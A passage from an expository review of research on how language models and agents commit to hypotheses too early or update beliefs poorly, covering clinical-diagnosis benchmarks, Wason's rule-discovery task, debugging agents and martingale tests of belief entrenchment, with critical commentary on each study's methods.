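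The best model reached a clinically supported diagnosis in fewer than a third of cases. A model can fail this test by getting the diagnosis wrong or by missing a scan, so the figure does not measure how often models stop early. MedGemma 27B requested more scans than any other model tested. More than half of its requests matched nothing in the case file, and its diagnoses were poor even when it obtained useful images.

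GPT-5.4 Mini looks much more like a model that stops too soon. It requested an average of 1.5 scans out of a possible six, so it missed most of the essential ones. Its diagnosis score was still only 0.08 below that of GPT-5.4. In one case it correctly diagnosed caudal regression syndrome, in which the lower spine fails to develop fully, without obtaining the MRI scans that physicians considered relevant.

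Some of these unsupported answers are probably informed guesses. Without any images, five models scored 0.26 on average, two-thirds of the 0.39 they scored when they could request scans. A patient's history can make one diagnosis much more likely than the rest, so answering early may be reasonable. In a clinic, the doctor would usually still want the scan, because a wrong guess about a brain lesion can be disastrous.

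The requirement to obtain every essential scan is also strict, given how much the physicians disagreed about which scans were essential. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 75.2% of the time, but they would often have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.36. Most disputes were over whether a scan was essential or optional, and senior physicians settled them. A model could therefore do a reasonable workup and still fail because it skipped a scan that one of the annotators thought optional.

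### Stopping early or misreading the images

To find out what held the models back, *DDx-TRACE* removed one difficulty at a time for five of them. One version showed all the images at once, so the model didn't have to request anything. Another revealed the scans one at a time in the order physicians preferred. In a third, the model still chose its own scans, but each came with an expert's written description. The table gives the diagnosis scores.

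| Model | Own requests | All images at once | Physicians' order | Own requests with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

Difficulty reading the images limited the models more than stopping early did. Showing them every scan prevented them from stopping before the important ones, but raised the average by only 0.03. Written descriptions raised it by 0.19, even though the models could still stop whenever they liked. The clearest example is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rose from 0.42 to 0.46 with every image and to 0.69 with descriptions of only the scans it requested.

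The comparison probably understates how much a model that reads scans well would lose by stopping early. An extra image helps little if the model can't interpret it, so the gain was only 0.03 partly because the models read scans poorly and partly because they searched adequately. No version included descriptions of every scan, which would have shown how much the models lost by skipping some scans when they could understand the rest. Besides making up for poor reading, the descriptions may have given the models part of the diagnosis, because deciding what matters in an image is part of diagnosing the patient.

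Qwen3.5-35B is a partial exception. When it chose its own scans, it requested only 1.9 on average. Revealing the scans in the physicians' order raised its score by 0.11, about half the gain from descriptions, while showing it everything at once raised the score by only 0.04. Qwen may have benefited from restating its diagnoses after each scan as well as from seeing more scans.

### Revising a provisional diagnosis

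Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied what happens to a model's first hypotheses. Their benchmark, VivaBench (October 2025), imitates the oral exams medical students take. The model first questions and examines the patient, then lists up to five provisional diagnoses with a confidence for each. It may then order tests, but can no longer question or examine the patient, before giving a revised list. They tested six models on 934 cases adapted from published reports.

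Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its first choice was right in 17% of provisional lists and 35% of final ones, compared with 69% when it received the whole case at once. The gap between 35% and 69% exaggerates the harm done by poor searching, because only the interactive version required the model to have ordered a supporting test to get credit for a correct diagnosis. With a looser standard that accepts closely related diagnoses, those two figures rise to 75% and 93%.

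The models left many of their allowed requests unused. They could make up to 15 requests for history and examination findings and up to six for tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.4 and 2.3 respectively, and Qwen 3 averaged 1.8 of each.

Chiu and colleagues name fixation on initial hypotheses as one of the main failures, but the lists of diagnoses changed a lot between the provisional and final stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped 3.1 diagnoses on average, added 2.3 and kept 0.8. Grok 3 Mini Beta came closer to fixation, keeping 2.7 diagnoses and dropping 1.6. Its accuracy rose by five percentage points, compared with 18 for Gemini.

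Five of the six models also became more confident, on average, in diagnoses that stayed on the list, by between 0.05 and 0.12. Chiu and colleagues report that this happened whether or not the diagnosis was correct, and they interpret it as a form of confirmation bias. But some increase should be expected, because a model drops the diagnoses that the tests count against and mostly keeps those that the tests supported or at least did not rule out. To demonstrate bias, one would have to show that confidence rose more than the test results justified.

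Chiu and colleagues also had a language model sort the failed cases by cause. It attributed 348 to poor hypothesis generation, 291 to premature closure and 90 to inadequate investigations. These categories are hard to separate, since a model that never proposes the right disease will also tend to stop before testing for it. Still, the counts suggest that starting with poor hypotheses was at least as common a problem as sticking to them.

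In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (July 2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues report what looks like stronger evidence of lock-in. They tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case has three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the detailed classification of the disease, and in each round the model requests information and gives a diagnosis. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the third round, a pattern the researchers call anchoring.

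However, even when models began with the right diagnosis, only 49.2% of their third-round diagnoses were fully right. Across all 630 model-case pairings, 58.4% of third-round diagnoses were not fully right, so the error rate after an initial error was only about seven points above average. Some gap would appear even without anchoring, because hard cases and weak models make errors likely in every round.

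Many correct diagnoses seemed to become incorrect because the later rounds required a more specific answer. A model would typically name the right disease, such as acute myeloid leukemia, but leave out the molecular subtype that determines the treatment, often without having looked for it. In the first two rounds the models obtained 57% of the available information, but in the third they obtained 26% and made an average of 1.8 requests. This resembles early answering more than lock-in, since the models settled for a broad diagnosis and stopped collecting the evidence that would have refined it.

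Models differed widely in how often they corrected their first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its imperfect first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These numbers are small, but they suggest that not every language model gets stuck on its first impression.

Braitsch and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 check the models' written reasoning for errors such as anchoring and premature closure. It found errors of any kind in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations. It did not count incomplete workups as errors, so a model could pass by reasoning sensibly about the findings it had, even if it failed to ask for the rest.

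### Whether the lists are too short

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) is often the source of headlines about narrow hypothesis lists. The team tested 21 models during 2025 on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual. Each case asks in turn for a differential diagnosis, suitable tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment plan. The models often failed more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions. They did best on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital system where much of the team works, says that every model got it right more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information.

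Rao and colleagues conclude that clinicians keep their uncertainty while "LLMs collapse prematurely onto single" answers, but their scoring can't establish this. The model must select every disease that applies, and an answer fails if it omits a correct disease or includes an incorrect one. A model that lists too many diseases therefore gets the same mark as one that lists too few. The study also tested no clinicians, so it provides no evidence that they would do better on the same questions.

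The models also look worse by the 80% figure than by the paper's accuracy measure, which seems to give partial credit. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, and in a regression, scores were about 21 points lower on differential-diagnosis questions than on final-diagnosis ones. Rao and colleagues switched off optional reasoning settings, which probably lowered some models' scores. Still, differential diagnosis was the weakest step for models of several generations, as it had been for ChatGPT in the same group's 2023 study, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*.

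The blood-cancer benchmark gives better evidence that the lists are too narrow. If the experts listed five alternative diagnoses, Braitsch and colleagues counted only the model's five best matches and penalized extra entries only when the list was very long. A model could therefore add several wrong alternatives without lowering its score, so a low score mostly reflects alternatives that it left out. The 32 models averaged 43.6% on this measure and 66.6% on the diagnosis itself, and every model scored lowest on the alternatives. Braitsch and colleagues caution that experts can reasonably disagree about which alternatives belong on a list.

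*DDx-TRACE* measures how models distribute probability over the four diagnoses they list, which shows whether the list contains plausible alternatives or filler. In the final confidence scores, Gemini 3 Flash placed about 77% of its probability on the correct diagnosis or an acceptable alternative, GPT-5.4 about 59% and MedGemma 27B about 37%. The average across all 13 models was 47%. If a model places most of its probability on diseases that don't fit the case, its next scan may be a sensible way to choose between the wrong hypotheses.

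### Models from late 2026

Most of the models above are at least half a year old. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested 31 models, including several released in the second half of 2026, on 333 cases written by clinicians. A model has 32 turns to question a simulated patient, use clinical tools and record a diagnosis. To pass, it must get the diagnosis right, raise every topic that the clinicians marked as necessary, carry out every required action and respect any restrictions on how it does so.

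| Model | Correct diagnosis | Necessary topics raised | All required actions done | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 84.4% | 49.8% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 88.0% | 39.3% | 24.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 83.2% | 87.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 76.5% | 53.8% | 18.9% |

The best models now get the diagnosis right about nine times in ten while gathering the evidence themselves, though these cases differ too much from SDBench's to compare the results directly with o3's. The low pass rates are due in large part to the all-or-nothing rule. The median case has four necessary topics and five required actions. A model with an independent 87% chance of completing each of these nine items would complete all nine only 29% of the time. The required actions can also include referrals and prescriptions, which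 don't test hypotheses.

The 32-turn limit explains little of the shortfall. On a subset of 50 cases, removing it raised the pass rate from 28% to 36% for GPT-6 Astra, from 34% to 38% for Claude Opus 5 and from 20% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 5. Each model passed between two and four more cases.

Fang, Li and colleagues also compared interactive diagnosis with diagnosis from a written intake summary that contained the patient's history but no test results. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 12.9 percentage points higher in the interactive version, so it used the additional evidence. DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy fell from 63.9% with the summary to 29.4% in the interactive version, although it could obtain more information by asking. A drop that large may come as much from trouble with the tools and dialogue as from committing too early.

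*Ask Before You Diagnose* (July 2026), a psychiatric benchmark, measures early stopping more directly. It reveals each case section by section and ends the case as soon as the model gives a diagnosis. Psychiatrists mark the earliest section at which they consider the information sufficient for a diagnosis, so one can count how many sections too soon the model stopped.

Real patient records create a different difficulty because they contain results only for tests that the original doctors ordered. *Safe to Stop?* (September 2026) uses records of 1,834 emergency-department visits for abdominal pain and lets an agent choose among 12 groups of tests. If the agent requests a test the doctors didn't order, it is charged the full price but receives no result, so an agent looking for a disease the doctors had overlooked would usually learn nothing.

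## Following one explanation in agent tasks

A model that misses a diagnosis may simply lack medical knowledge. Psychologists have long studied hypothesis testing with a task that requires almost no knowledge. In 1960 Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6, told them the triple fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The experimenter told them whether each one fitted. The rule was that the three numbers had to be in increasing order.

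### Tests that cannot expose a guess

Suppose the rule is that three numbers must increase, but someone guesses that they must go up by two and tries 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24. Both get a yes, as would any other triple that goes up by two, so tests of this kind can never show that the guess is too narrow. In Bayesian terms, a yes to such a triple has probability 1 under both rules, so it cannot shift belief from one to the other. Testing 1-2-3 would distinguish the two rules, because it fits the true rule but not the guess.

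Psychologists call the habit of trying cases that fit one's guess the positive test strategy. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) gives it as the presumed reason why people find Wason's rule so hard to discover. But the strategy works well when the guess is too broad. If the guess were "increasing" and the true rule "goes up by two", then 1-2-3 would fit the guess and get a no. A triple that breaks the guess can also be useless, as with 6-4-2, which breaks both rules and so gets a no either way. Whether a test counts as confirming search therefore depends on which rival rules are plausible as well as on whether it fits the guess.

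Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the task for language models in *Failing to Falsify*. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of eleven set-ups. Each game began with a triple such as 79-43-31 and a hidden rule such as "all prime numbers" or "non-increasing". The model then stated a guess and proposed a test in each of 45 rounds. It succeeded if any of its guesses was right, even if it later abandoned that guess.

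Wason divided the number of triples that did not fit a person's current guess by the number that did. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the others. On the same measure, the models ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly proposed triples that fitted its guess. The models found between 6% and 73% of the rules.

Models with higher ratios tended to find more rules. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a ratio of 0.66. But the three models that ran in both modes show a different pattern:

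| Model | Rules found without reasoning | Ratio | Rules found with reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |

Reasoning made all three models more successful, although it also made their tests more confirmatory. It probably helped them generate the right rule, which can outweigh a poor choice of tests.

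The ratio also misclassifies some good tests. If a model guesses "contains a prime" when the rule is "all prime numbers", the triple 79-44-30 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes the guess. The ratio still counts this test as confirming. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha raised this objection against Wason in 1987. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad.

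Changing how a model searches gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing different models. When Jhaveri and colleagues told models to try a triple that was the opposite of their previous one in some respect, all six reasoning models found more rules, and their ratios rose. But QwQ-32B's success rose by nine points while its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37, so the instruction may also help in other ways.

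They found a similar correlation in the blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed for children. Some objects, called blickets, turn on a machine, and the player must work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs one of them or all of them. Llama-3.3-70B solved 78% of these games with a ratio of 0.82. A version with extra reasoning training solved 41% with a ratio of 0.43.

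### Finding faults in software

Debugging gives an agent far more places to look than a number game. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agent gets an incident report and the code from before the fix, and must name the code blocks that caused the failure. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 72.6% of the faulty blocks on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8%.

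Jiang and colleagues describe a recurring failure they call tunnel vision, in which an agent settles on a plausible explanation near the symptom and keeps elaborating it. One bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, left old data in memory while the servers elected a new leader. Much of the incident report was about the group of servers, so agents often searched only the folder of group-management code. The fault was four lines in the shutdown code, one folder up. In one run, GPT-5.3-Codex kept to the group-management code and attributed the bug to synchronization between servers. In another, it started with similar searches, added the word "shutdown" and found the fault.

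To measure how often agents moved on from their first idea, the team checked whether the files named in the final diagnosis were among the first two source files the agent had opened. They were not in 26 of 124 runs (21.0%), which the team calls "late recovery", although 17 of these runs still failed. In the other 98 runs, the diagnosis named a file the agent had opened early. Of these, 71 succeeded because the agent had looked in the right place first. The remaining 27, or 22% of all runs, failed. That figure is an upper limit on fixation, because an agent can open the right file and blame the wrong lines.

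Most of these runs used older models, so the rates may not hold for GPT-6 Astra. OpenCode, the agent software used for 103 of the runs, ran mainly with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini in this study.

Agents did much better when the incident report was more specific. On bugs without a usable stack trace (a record of where the program crashed), GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the faulty blocks when the report named the faulty function and 65.6% when it named no relevant code. Jiang and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that agents have limited ability to revise early hypotheses, but any investigator would do worse with fewer clues. Misleading clues are a better test of that ability. When the report named no relevant code, GPT-5.2-Codex found 44.9% of the faulty blocks without a stack trace and 14.3% with one that pointed to a different component. This fits the idea that agents follow the first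 lead too far, but only seven bugs had such a misleading trace, and faults that cross components may be harder anyway.

*From Finding to Fixing* (2026) tested the effect of suggested fault locations across 16,248 repair attempts. The suggestions strongly influenced where agents searched first, but more accurate suggestions did not consistently lead to larger gains in repairs. If agents usually stayed where they first looked, accuracy should have strongly affected how many bugs they fixed. Agents may often recover from a bad suggestion, or they may fail at the repair even after a good one.

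In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) looked for fixation in agents' written reasoning. They gave six open-weight models the alerts from failures in two cloud applications and asked for three ranked explanations. GPT-5 then read 3,073 of the reasoning records and marked 16 kinds of error. One was anchoring, which they defined as fixating prematurely on one hypothesis and neglecting alternatives. Another was failing to revise a claim that later evidence contradicted.

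Both errors were among the clearest predictors of a wrong answer. When GPT-5 marked either one, the model's accuracy was lower by at least 15 percentage points, and by at least 45% in relative terms. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the records and reported high agreement (a kappa of 0.92). Still, the association does not show that fixation caused the wrong answers. A difficult fault could lead a model to a wrong answer and also leave it with no good alternatives to discuss, and a judge may be more likely to call an explanation anchored if it seems implausible.

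Investigating step by step made little difference for the strongest model, Qwen3-32B. On the first application, one of its three explanations was right in 36% of cases when it got all the evidence at once and in 35% when it chose what to inspect. On the second, harder application, the figures were 7% and 9%.

The models were often more accurate, by up to about six points, without the alerts about calls between services. When given those alerts, they concentrated on which service called which and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. This is closer to a narrow hypothesis list than to lock-in, because a prominent kind of evidence determined which explanations the models considered.

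### When questions stop being informative

In deduction games, the agent has to decide what to ask. The murder mystery in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) is designed to encourage fixation, since the culprit may be a witness or a background character instead of a declared suspect. But the prompt includes a warning not to focus on one character too early, so success in the game would not show how agents behave without that warning.

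Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, offer a mathematical account of how an agent's questions stop being useful. They describe the agent's picture of the problem as a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible answer. If the true answer is s*, the agent's distance from the truth is

Ψ(b) = −log b(s*)

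This measure is zero when the agent is certain of the truth and grows as the agent considers the truth less likely. An agent's actual belief will differ from the ideal given by Bayes' rule, and Zou and colleagues call the accumulated difference "belief deviation."

Their key assumption is that an agent's updating errors grow with Ψ, its distance from the truth. Once Ψ is large enough, each update leaves the agent further from the truth than an ideal update would, by at least mΨ − c on average, where m and c are constants for that agent. Suppose an ideal reasoner would reduce Ψ by at most 1 per question on average, and let m be 0.2 and c be 0. At Ψ = 2 the minimum average error is only 0.4, so the agent can still make progress. At Ψ = 5 or above the error is at least 1, which cancels the most that a question can achieve, so the agent cannot expect to get closer to the truth. Zou and colleagues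 call this range the belief-trap region. The agent also chooses its next question from its faulty belief, so its questions tend to become repetitive or irrelevant. When Zou and colleagues fitted the assumption to two Qwen2.5 models that were inferring a user's taste in films, errors grew with distance in both.

Researchers cannot read Ψ directly from a language model, so they look for outward signs that an agent is stuck and end a training run early when one appears. In a number-guessing game, the sign is a guess that earlier feedback has ruled out. In a task where the agent identifies logic circuits, it is three questions in a row that eliminate no candidates. In puzzles where a judge answers yes-or-no questions about a strange story, it is five consecutive replies of "unknown".

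The first of these signs can be wrong. Suppose the hidden number is 1234, 1235, 1236 or 1237, and the feedback counts correct digits in the right place and correct digits in the wrong place. Guessing 1234 only separates that candidate from the other three, while guessing 4895, which cannot be the answer, separates 1234, 1235 and the remaining pair from one another. As in Wason's task, a test that contradicts the leading hypotheses can be the most useful one.

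A more basic problem with treating belief deviation as premature commitment is that Ψ can be the same whether or not an agent has committed to an answer. It is 9.2 both for an agent that considers 10,000 answers equally likely and for one that is 99.99% sure of one wrong answer and gives the truth the remaining 0.01%. An agent may also drift because it forgets or misreads earlier replies, without favoring any one explanation.

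Success rates in these games depended heavily on the type of problem. Without extra training, o3-mini found 95% of the hidden numbers and 93% of the circuits, but met the standard for inferring film preferences in only 45% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91%, 92% and 17% on the same tasks. Zou and colleagues point out that the first two tasks have a limited list of possible answers, which a model can work through, whereas preferences vary continuously.

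### Stable behavior across repeated runs

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for commitment inside the model. They ran an agent, Llama-3.1-70B with search tools, ten times on each of 100 questions from the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA. Half of the questions needed several rounds of searching. The runs differed because the agent's output was partly random.

They recorded the model's hidden state at each step, a list of 8,192 numbers that a layer of the network computes while processing text. They measured how similar these lists were across the ten runs of each question. For the agent's behavior, they measured how much the number of steps varied between runs, dividing the standard deviation by the mean.

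At step 4, in a middle layer, run lengths varied less for questions with more similar hidden states (r = −0.35, across 94 questions). The correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation. The researchers found this step and layer by scanning 55 combinations, but the correlation remained significant after they corrected for the size of the search. They also found negative correlations in Qwen2.5-72B (−0.65) and Phi-3 (−0.36), and in Llama on another set of questions, StrategyQA (−0.83).

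Similarity in the retrieved text explains much of the original correlation. If ten runs retrieve the same articles, the model processes nearly the same text each time, so its hidden states and behavior should also be similar. Text similarity predicted stable run lengths better than the hidden states did (r = −0.63). After Mehta and Datta controlled for text similarity, the correlation with hidden states was 0.09, not distinguishable from zero.

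The signal also disappeared on hard questions, where it would be most useful, with a correlation of −0.02 compared with −0.57 on easy ones. Hidden-state similarity did not separate right answers from confidently wrong ones either. It averaged 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent usually got right and 0.932 on 21 that it usually got wrong while mostly repeating the same answer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

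That last comparison may be weak because the marking seems to have been strict. In the main experiment, the agent got 64 questions right in every run and 23 wrong in every run. In a later experiment with more lenient answer matching, the standard agent was right 92% of the time and consistently right on 89 of 100 questions. Some of the agent's answers to the 21 "confidently wrong" questions may therefore have been acceptable.

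The later experiment tested whether an instruction could make the agent settle. After step 3, Mehta and Datta told the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy, added neutral filler text, or added nothing.

| | Standard agent | Filler | Commitment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Variation in run length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

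The commitment prompt reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler and by 15% compared with the standard agent, but the second reduction was not significant after correction. The prompt did not improve accuracy. The filler made hidden states more similar while run lengths became, if anything, more variable, so hidden states can become more similar just because the runs contain the same extra text.

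Mehta and Datta also built a monitor that uses three partial runs to predict which questions will produce variable behavior. Given one variable and one stable question, it ranks them correctly about 81% of the time. The monitor could help people decide where to use extra runs or human review, but an answer can still be wrong when the predicted variability is low.

Stability across runs is not evidence of premature commitment. Ten runs that find the same decisive article at step 2 should reach the same answer, and ten runs could all switch hypotheses at the same point. Showing that an agent settled too soon would require giving it evidence against its hypothesis and checking whether it revises the hypothesis. Mehta and Datta note that they never directly observed an agent reject such a correction.

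### Answering on fabricated evidence

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) studied questions on which the available evidence cannot justify a confident answer. In the main experiment, twelve models advised a client on 40 questions about whether a price would rise over the next ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. A model could give a probability, search the web or decline, and Aggarwal counted any probability as commitment. The models committed 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators.

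Aggarwal then replaced real numbers with numbers from the wrong date. In this experiment, on 24 different events, the models committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full panel of real data. The rate was 38.3% when only the technical indicators came from the wrong date, and 36.8% when every number did. Aggarwal concludes that the models respond to the authority of the presentation rather than the information in it. But the similar rates are unsurprising, because the false panels were internally consistent and the models had no way to tell them from real ones. The models' mistake was to treat either kind of panel as a reason to answer, since even the real indicators are almost useless for predicting the coming price.

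The increase came mostly from three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4.2% of the time with the short panel, 62.5% with the full panel and 70.8% with the partly false panel. Three models nearly always committed and four never did, although one of those four mostly gave unreadable output.

"Commitment" here also means only that a model gave an answer, which is weaker than settling on a hypothesis. A model that gives a 52% chance of a rise counts as committed, though it barely favors a rise. In the main experiment, the average distance between the stated probability and 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points as the evidence increased. With the full panel, the models committed in 54.0% of cases if all answers count, but in 7.5% if only answers at least 15 points from 50% count. The panel mostly changed whether the models answered, which looks more like a policy of answering than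 overconfidence.

The models could recognize the problem when asked. When told to decide first whether a question was knowable, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and they almost never answered a question after calling it unpredictable. This instruction cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while a similarly long reminder to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%. The panels themselves did not confuse the models. In a related experiment, the models answered correctly 99.9% of the time when the same kind of panel contained the answer.

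Aggarwal also trained a small model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model's commitment rate on the original 40 questions fell to zero, but the training stopped working when the required response format left no room for reasoning.

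## Updating beliefs as evidence arrives

Aggarwal recorded whether models answered, which shows little about how much the evidence had changed their beliefs. A locked-in model changes its beliefs too little when evidence counts against them, and an over-switching model changes them too much. To tell which error a model is making, a researcher needs to know its beliefs before and after the evidence and have a standard for how much they should have changed.

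### Reading a model's beliefs

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an option is to ask it to state a probability. Another is to use the probabilities it computes as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it might write next. If the text so far ends with "My answer is:", the probabilities of "a" and "b" can serve as the model's confidence in those two options. Researchers can also force the model to pick an option, or ask the same question many times and count the answers.

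These measures can disagree about the same model and the same question. If a model is 60% sure a patient has pneumonia, a forced choice gives "pneumonia", but it would give the same answer at 51% or 99%. Repeated sampling gives "pneumonia" 60% of the time if the model answers in proportion to its confidence, and every time if it always picks the most likely option. Token probabilities also depend on wording. If the model might write either "pneumonia" or "lung infection", the two phrases split the probability between them. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn against treating the probability of the next word as the probability of a disease.

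The probabilities a language model states depend on how it is asked for them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude for all the probabilities in Bayes' rule. Both models gave substantially different answers depending on whether they had to state the likelihoods before or after the priors and posteriors, whereas a reasoner with settled beliefs would give the same answers in either order.

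Researchers can check a model's confidence against how often it is right. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, using 40,000 questions that asked which of two latitudes was correct for a city. The raw token probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the model's internal scores by 3.3 before converting them to probabilities. This correction lowers a raw confidence of 96% to 72%.

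### The martingale test

One test of updating doesn't require knowing the right answer. It relies on a property that the three-disease example illustrated: a rational agent's expected next belief equals its present belief. A quantity that behaves this way is called a martingale. If b is the agent's belief at time t, then:

E[b at time t + 1 | everything known at time t] = b at time t

An agent's current belief should therefore not predict the direction of its next change. To check this, one collects earlier and later beliefs on many questions and fits a line:

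change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

Suppose a model that starts at 80% ends at 84% on average, and one that starts at 20% ends at 16%. The changes differ by 8 points and the starting beliefs by 60, so the slope β₁ is about 0.13. A positive slope means the model moves further toward whatever it believed first, while with a negative slope its beliefs tend to move back toward the middle.

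*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this slope to measure what the researchers call belief entrenchment. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, three kinds of question: forecasts from prediction sites, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The models reasoned step by step, and a separate judge model scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1.

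The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.037 is small, but it compounds, so two beliefs that start 40 points apart would be about 50 points apart after six steps.

The three negative slopes all came from paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to hold to its first view. That prompt should have produced the most entrenchment, so the measure may not be working properly there. For paper reviews, He and colleagues report an average slope of 0.086, which also appears to count those three slopes as positive. With their negative signs restored, the average is 0.057.

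Models also made worse forecasts in set-ups where the slope was further from zero. He et al. conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy, but their evidence is a correlation across set-ups, and they did not find it for paper reviews. Even with a slope of zero, the forecasts were only slightly better than always predicting 50%.

A positive slope can also arise without premature commitment. If a model assigns 60% probability to claims that turn out to be true 80% of the time, good evidence will usually push its belief upward, and the slope will be positive even if every update follows Bayes' rule. The judge could also create a slope by itself. If a model hedges in its opening sentences and writes plainly at the end, the judge will rate its confidence as rising even though it may not have changed.

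The test also misses the most complete form of lock-in. A model that ignores all evidence never changes its belief, so its slope is exactly zero and it passes. He et al. studied only what happens as a model reasons by itself and left its response to new outside evidence for later work.

### What noisy measurements do

Random errors in measuring beliefs push the slope down. If the judge happens to read a belief as 5 points too high, its next reading will probably be lower even though the belief has not changed. Let V be the variance of the true beliefs across questions and σ² the variance of the measurement errors, and assume that the errors are independent. A perfectly rational agent then gets a slope of:

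−σ² / (V + σ²)

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the slope is about −0.038. That would be enough to hide as much entrenchment as He and colleagues found in forecasting. Their judge's readings did contain errors, since its scores correlated at only 0.72 to 0.88 with those of other judges, two of them human. The true slopes may therefore be larger than the published ones.

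*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the martingale test to agents and corrects for this bias. It also uses a test by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin that compares how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the squared change in the belief b, and uncertainty is b(1 − b). Suppose a belief of 0.5 is equally likely to move to 0.8 or 0.2. The movement is 0.09 either way, and uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

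For a rational agent, belief movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. An agent that keeps swinging between hypotheses will show more movement than uncertainty reduction, so comparing the two can test for over-switching. But measurement noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the measured movement at every step, so a steady agent can look like one that over-switches. A frozen belief also passes the test, because both quantities are zero.

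Both tests can also check whether a model is consistent when it receives no new information. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a series of a model's own answers, which should not drift systematically.

### Sticking to a visible answer

Researchers can detect a frozen belief only if they can calculate how much new evidence should change it. Kumaran and colleagues used advice with a stated accuracy. Gemma first chose one of two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then presented advice from a fictional language model, along with that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, opposed it, or was blanked out. The prompt either displayed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

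The researchers had recorded the first token probabilities, so they knew how confident Gemma had been even when it could no longer see its answer. From this they worked out what its confidence should be after the advice. The table compares that figure with Gemma's actual final confidence in its first answer.

| First answer | Advice | Changed its answer | Error in final confidence (percentage points) |
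|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | None | about 12% | 0 |
| Hidden | Agrees | almost never | +5 |
| Hidden | Opposes | 85% | −30 |
| Visible | None | never | +21 |
| Visible | Agrees | never | +9 |
| Visible | Opposes | 39% | +9 |

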